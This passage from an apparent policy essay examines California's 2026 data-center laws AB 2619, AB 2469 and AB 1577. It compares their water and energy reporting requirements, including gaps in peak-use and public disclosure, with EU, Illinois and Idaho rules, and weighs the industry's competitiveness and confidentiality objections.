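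**AB 2619**, also by Papan, comes closest to what Kiparsky wanted. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), covers data centers of every size. Before an owner applies for a first business license or permit, it must give its water supplier a good-faith estimate of expected use, the source of the water, and the projected volume for the maximum day, the maximum month and an average year. It must give the city or county the same information when it applies. At each renewal, it must report to the city or county the type of cooling system and the previous calendar year's water use, divided into drinking water, recycled water and other undrinkable water. The owner makes these statements under penalty of perjury.

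The law requires a forecast of peak water use but not a report of the actual peak. A data center that predicts 500,000 gallons on its hottest day and then uses 900,000 doesn't have to report the difference, although its water supplier may notice. Data centers that already have a license never have to give a peak figure. The law sets no interval for renewals, so the frequency of reports depends on local licensing rules. It also counts water "withdrawn, delivered, or otherwise used", so the reports don't show how much evaporated.

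Lawmakers narrowed the bill before it became law. The June 2026 version, which Anderson and Stellato reproduce, also required owners to report indirect use, defined as the water withdrawn to generate their electricity. It defined total use as direct plus indirect use. The signed law drops indirect use but still requires owners to report both "total water use and direct water use". It defines only direct use, as all water used on site, so it is unclear what reporting total use would add.

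**AB 2469**, Papan's other bill, applies once, before a city or county approves a new data center or an expansion that raises peak water use. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), the developer must submit its projected water use, its efficiency measures and a water supply assessment, which studies whether local supplies can meet the demand. From 2028, it must also submit a plan for five levels of drought, including temporary cuts in computing load where necessary. The developer must pay the full cost of any pipes, storage or treatment works that the water supplier says the project needs.

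An earlier version of AB 2469 went much further than the final law. CalMatters' *AB 2469* (2026), a page that tracks the bill's amendments, shows that cities could have requested a "water use assessment" with maximum and average daily demand, the amount consumed by each use, and whether that use was seasonal. The developer would also have had to compare its cooling method with alternatives, counting water used both at the site and at the power plant. That comparison would have shown a council whether dry cooling saved water overall, and it is the most important provision missing from the final law. Lawmakers knew why peak demand mattered, since a legislative analysis of AB 2469 cites Han and colleagues on data centers' unusually high peaking factors. AB 2619's forecast supplies some of the missing information.

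**AB 1577**, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to data centers of 10 megawatts or more and requires no water figures, according to the signed version in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026). Operators must report at least once a year to the California Energy Commission, with monthly figures for items such as electricity use, PUE and fuel burned on site. The commission will publish the results only in anonymized and aggregated form. The bill's first version did cover water, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it in May as requiring monthly reporting of water and energy data by data centers of 500 kilowatts or more. Press accounts often present AB 1577 as a third water law, and Maxwell, following CalMatters, groups it with the other two.

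Researchers may find a site's water use in a city's license files, but the state's published data won't include the electricity figure they need to calculate the site's water usage effectiveness (WUE).

Neither of Papan's laws requires anyone to publish what owners report. AB 2619 still improves on the vetoed bill, because the figures will reach the city or county instead of stopping at the water supplier. Residents and journalists will probably have to request the figures from each local government separately, and may face confidentiality claims.

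### Europe and other states

Bauer-Kahan presented AB 1577 as following the European Union's standards, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Renew Push to Track Data Center Impacts*. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report each year to a European database. They must report their total water intake, how much of it is drinking water, and their energy use, floor area and refrigerants. California's signed law covers many of the same items but not water.

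Under the European rules, the public sees less than officials do. The directive requires operators to publish their data but exempts business secrets. The regulation keeps each site's database entries confidential, with totals released by country. Yearly intake figures also don't show peak water use.

A national rule is unlikely soon in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency declared in June 2026 that it would not set nationwide standards for data centers, Anderson and Stellato report, and few states had adopted policies on data centers' water use by then. A failed Illinois bill would have required operators to report their monthly water use, the share used for cooling, and the cooling method to the state each year. The state would have published only aggregated figures and could have fined operators up to $10,000 per violation. Idaho passed a law that treats data centers'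 water use as conflicting with the public interest when they seek new water rights. The law's effect may be limited because many data centers buy water from cities that already hold the rights.

| Rule | Use at each site | Peak-day use | Cooling method | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2619 | Yes, at license renewal | Forecast for new sites only | Yes, at license renewal | No publication required |
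| California AB 2469 | Forecast only | Not required | Not required | No publication required |
| California AB 1577 | No water data | No | Refrigerants only | Aggregated energy data |
| Illinois SB 2181 (failed) | Yes, by month | No | Yes | Aggregated data |
| European Union | Yes, by year | No | Refrigerants only | Totals by country |

California's omission of measured peaks is typical. In *Transparency on the Water Demand of AI Infrastructure*, Kassir (2026) reviewed the bills that more than a dozen states introduced in early 2026 and found that over half did not mention peak demand. Kassir relies on Han's study and works at the California Institute of Technology, as does one of Han's co-authors. Kassir's criticism of the omission still holds for any bill meant to help a town judge a proposed project, but, as Kassir acknowledges, it matters less for a state that wants to track total use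 or set tax incentives.

AB 2619 would help to test Altman's claim that data centers have given up evaporative cooling. License renewals would show what kind of cooling system each California site uses, as long as cities don't accept "closed loop" as an answer. But the purpose-built campuses on OpenAI's list are all in other states, so OpenAI would have to report only on the buildings it rents in California, if any.

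### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the seven bills, arguing that more regulation would make California less competitive. In 2025 a Stanford report had warned that the state could lose property tax revenue, union construction jobs and AI talent if construction moved elsewhere. LAist replied that industries have predicted such departures for decades and that the argument often fails under longer scrutiny. Reporting a few water figures is trivial for a large data center, but having to pay for new water infrastructure could be a significant expense, and a developer might well choose another state to avoid it.

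Papan defended the bills by saying, "You cannot manage what you cannot measure" (Liou, 2026, *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*). That is slightly inaccurate, because utilities already meter their customers. But there is nothing to meter before construction, and the city council that votes on a project may not run the water system. A forecast in time for the decision and outside access to the utility's measurements have been missing. Lawmakers also noted in AB 2619 that California has long required individual businesses to report withdrawals and discharges that may affect the state's water.

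Concerns about confidentiality shaped the laws more than any other objection. Opponents of the early version of AB 1577 called detailed monthly reporting a burden and a security risk, and the final law limits public access to protect confidential and proprietary information. Confidentiality makes some sense for electricity use, which gives competitors a fair idea of how much computing a site does. The argument is much weaker for water, because water use per kilowatt-hour varies so much between Microsoft's locations that a competitor who knew only a site's water use could learn very little about its computers. Microsoft publishes its figures anyway, and Google has kept expanding in The Dalles since its water use there became public.

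Reporting has costs, and Kassir warns that badly designed rules can give an appearance of accountability without improving decisions. That is a reason to choose the figures carefully and to include the highest daily water use, which is one more number from a meter the site or its utility already reads.
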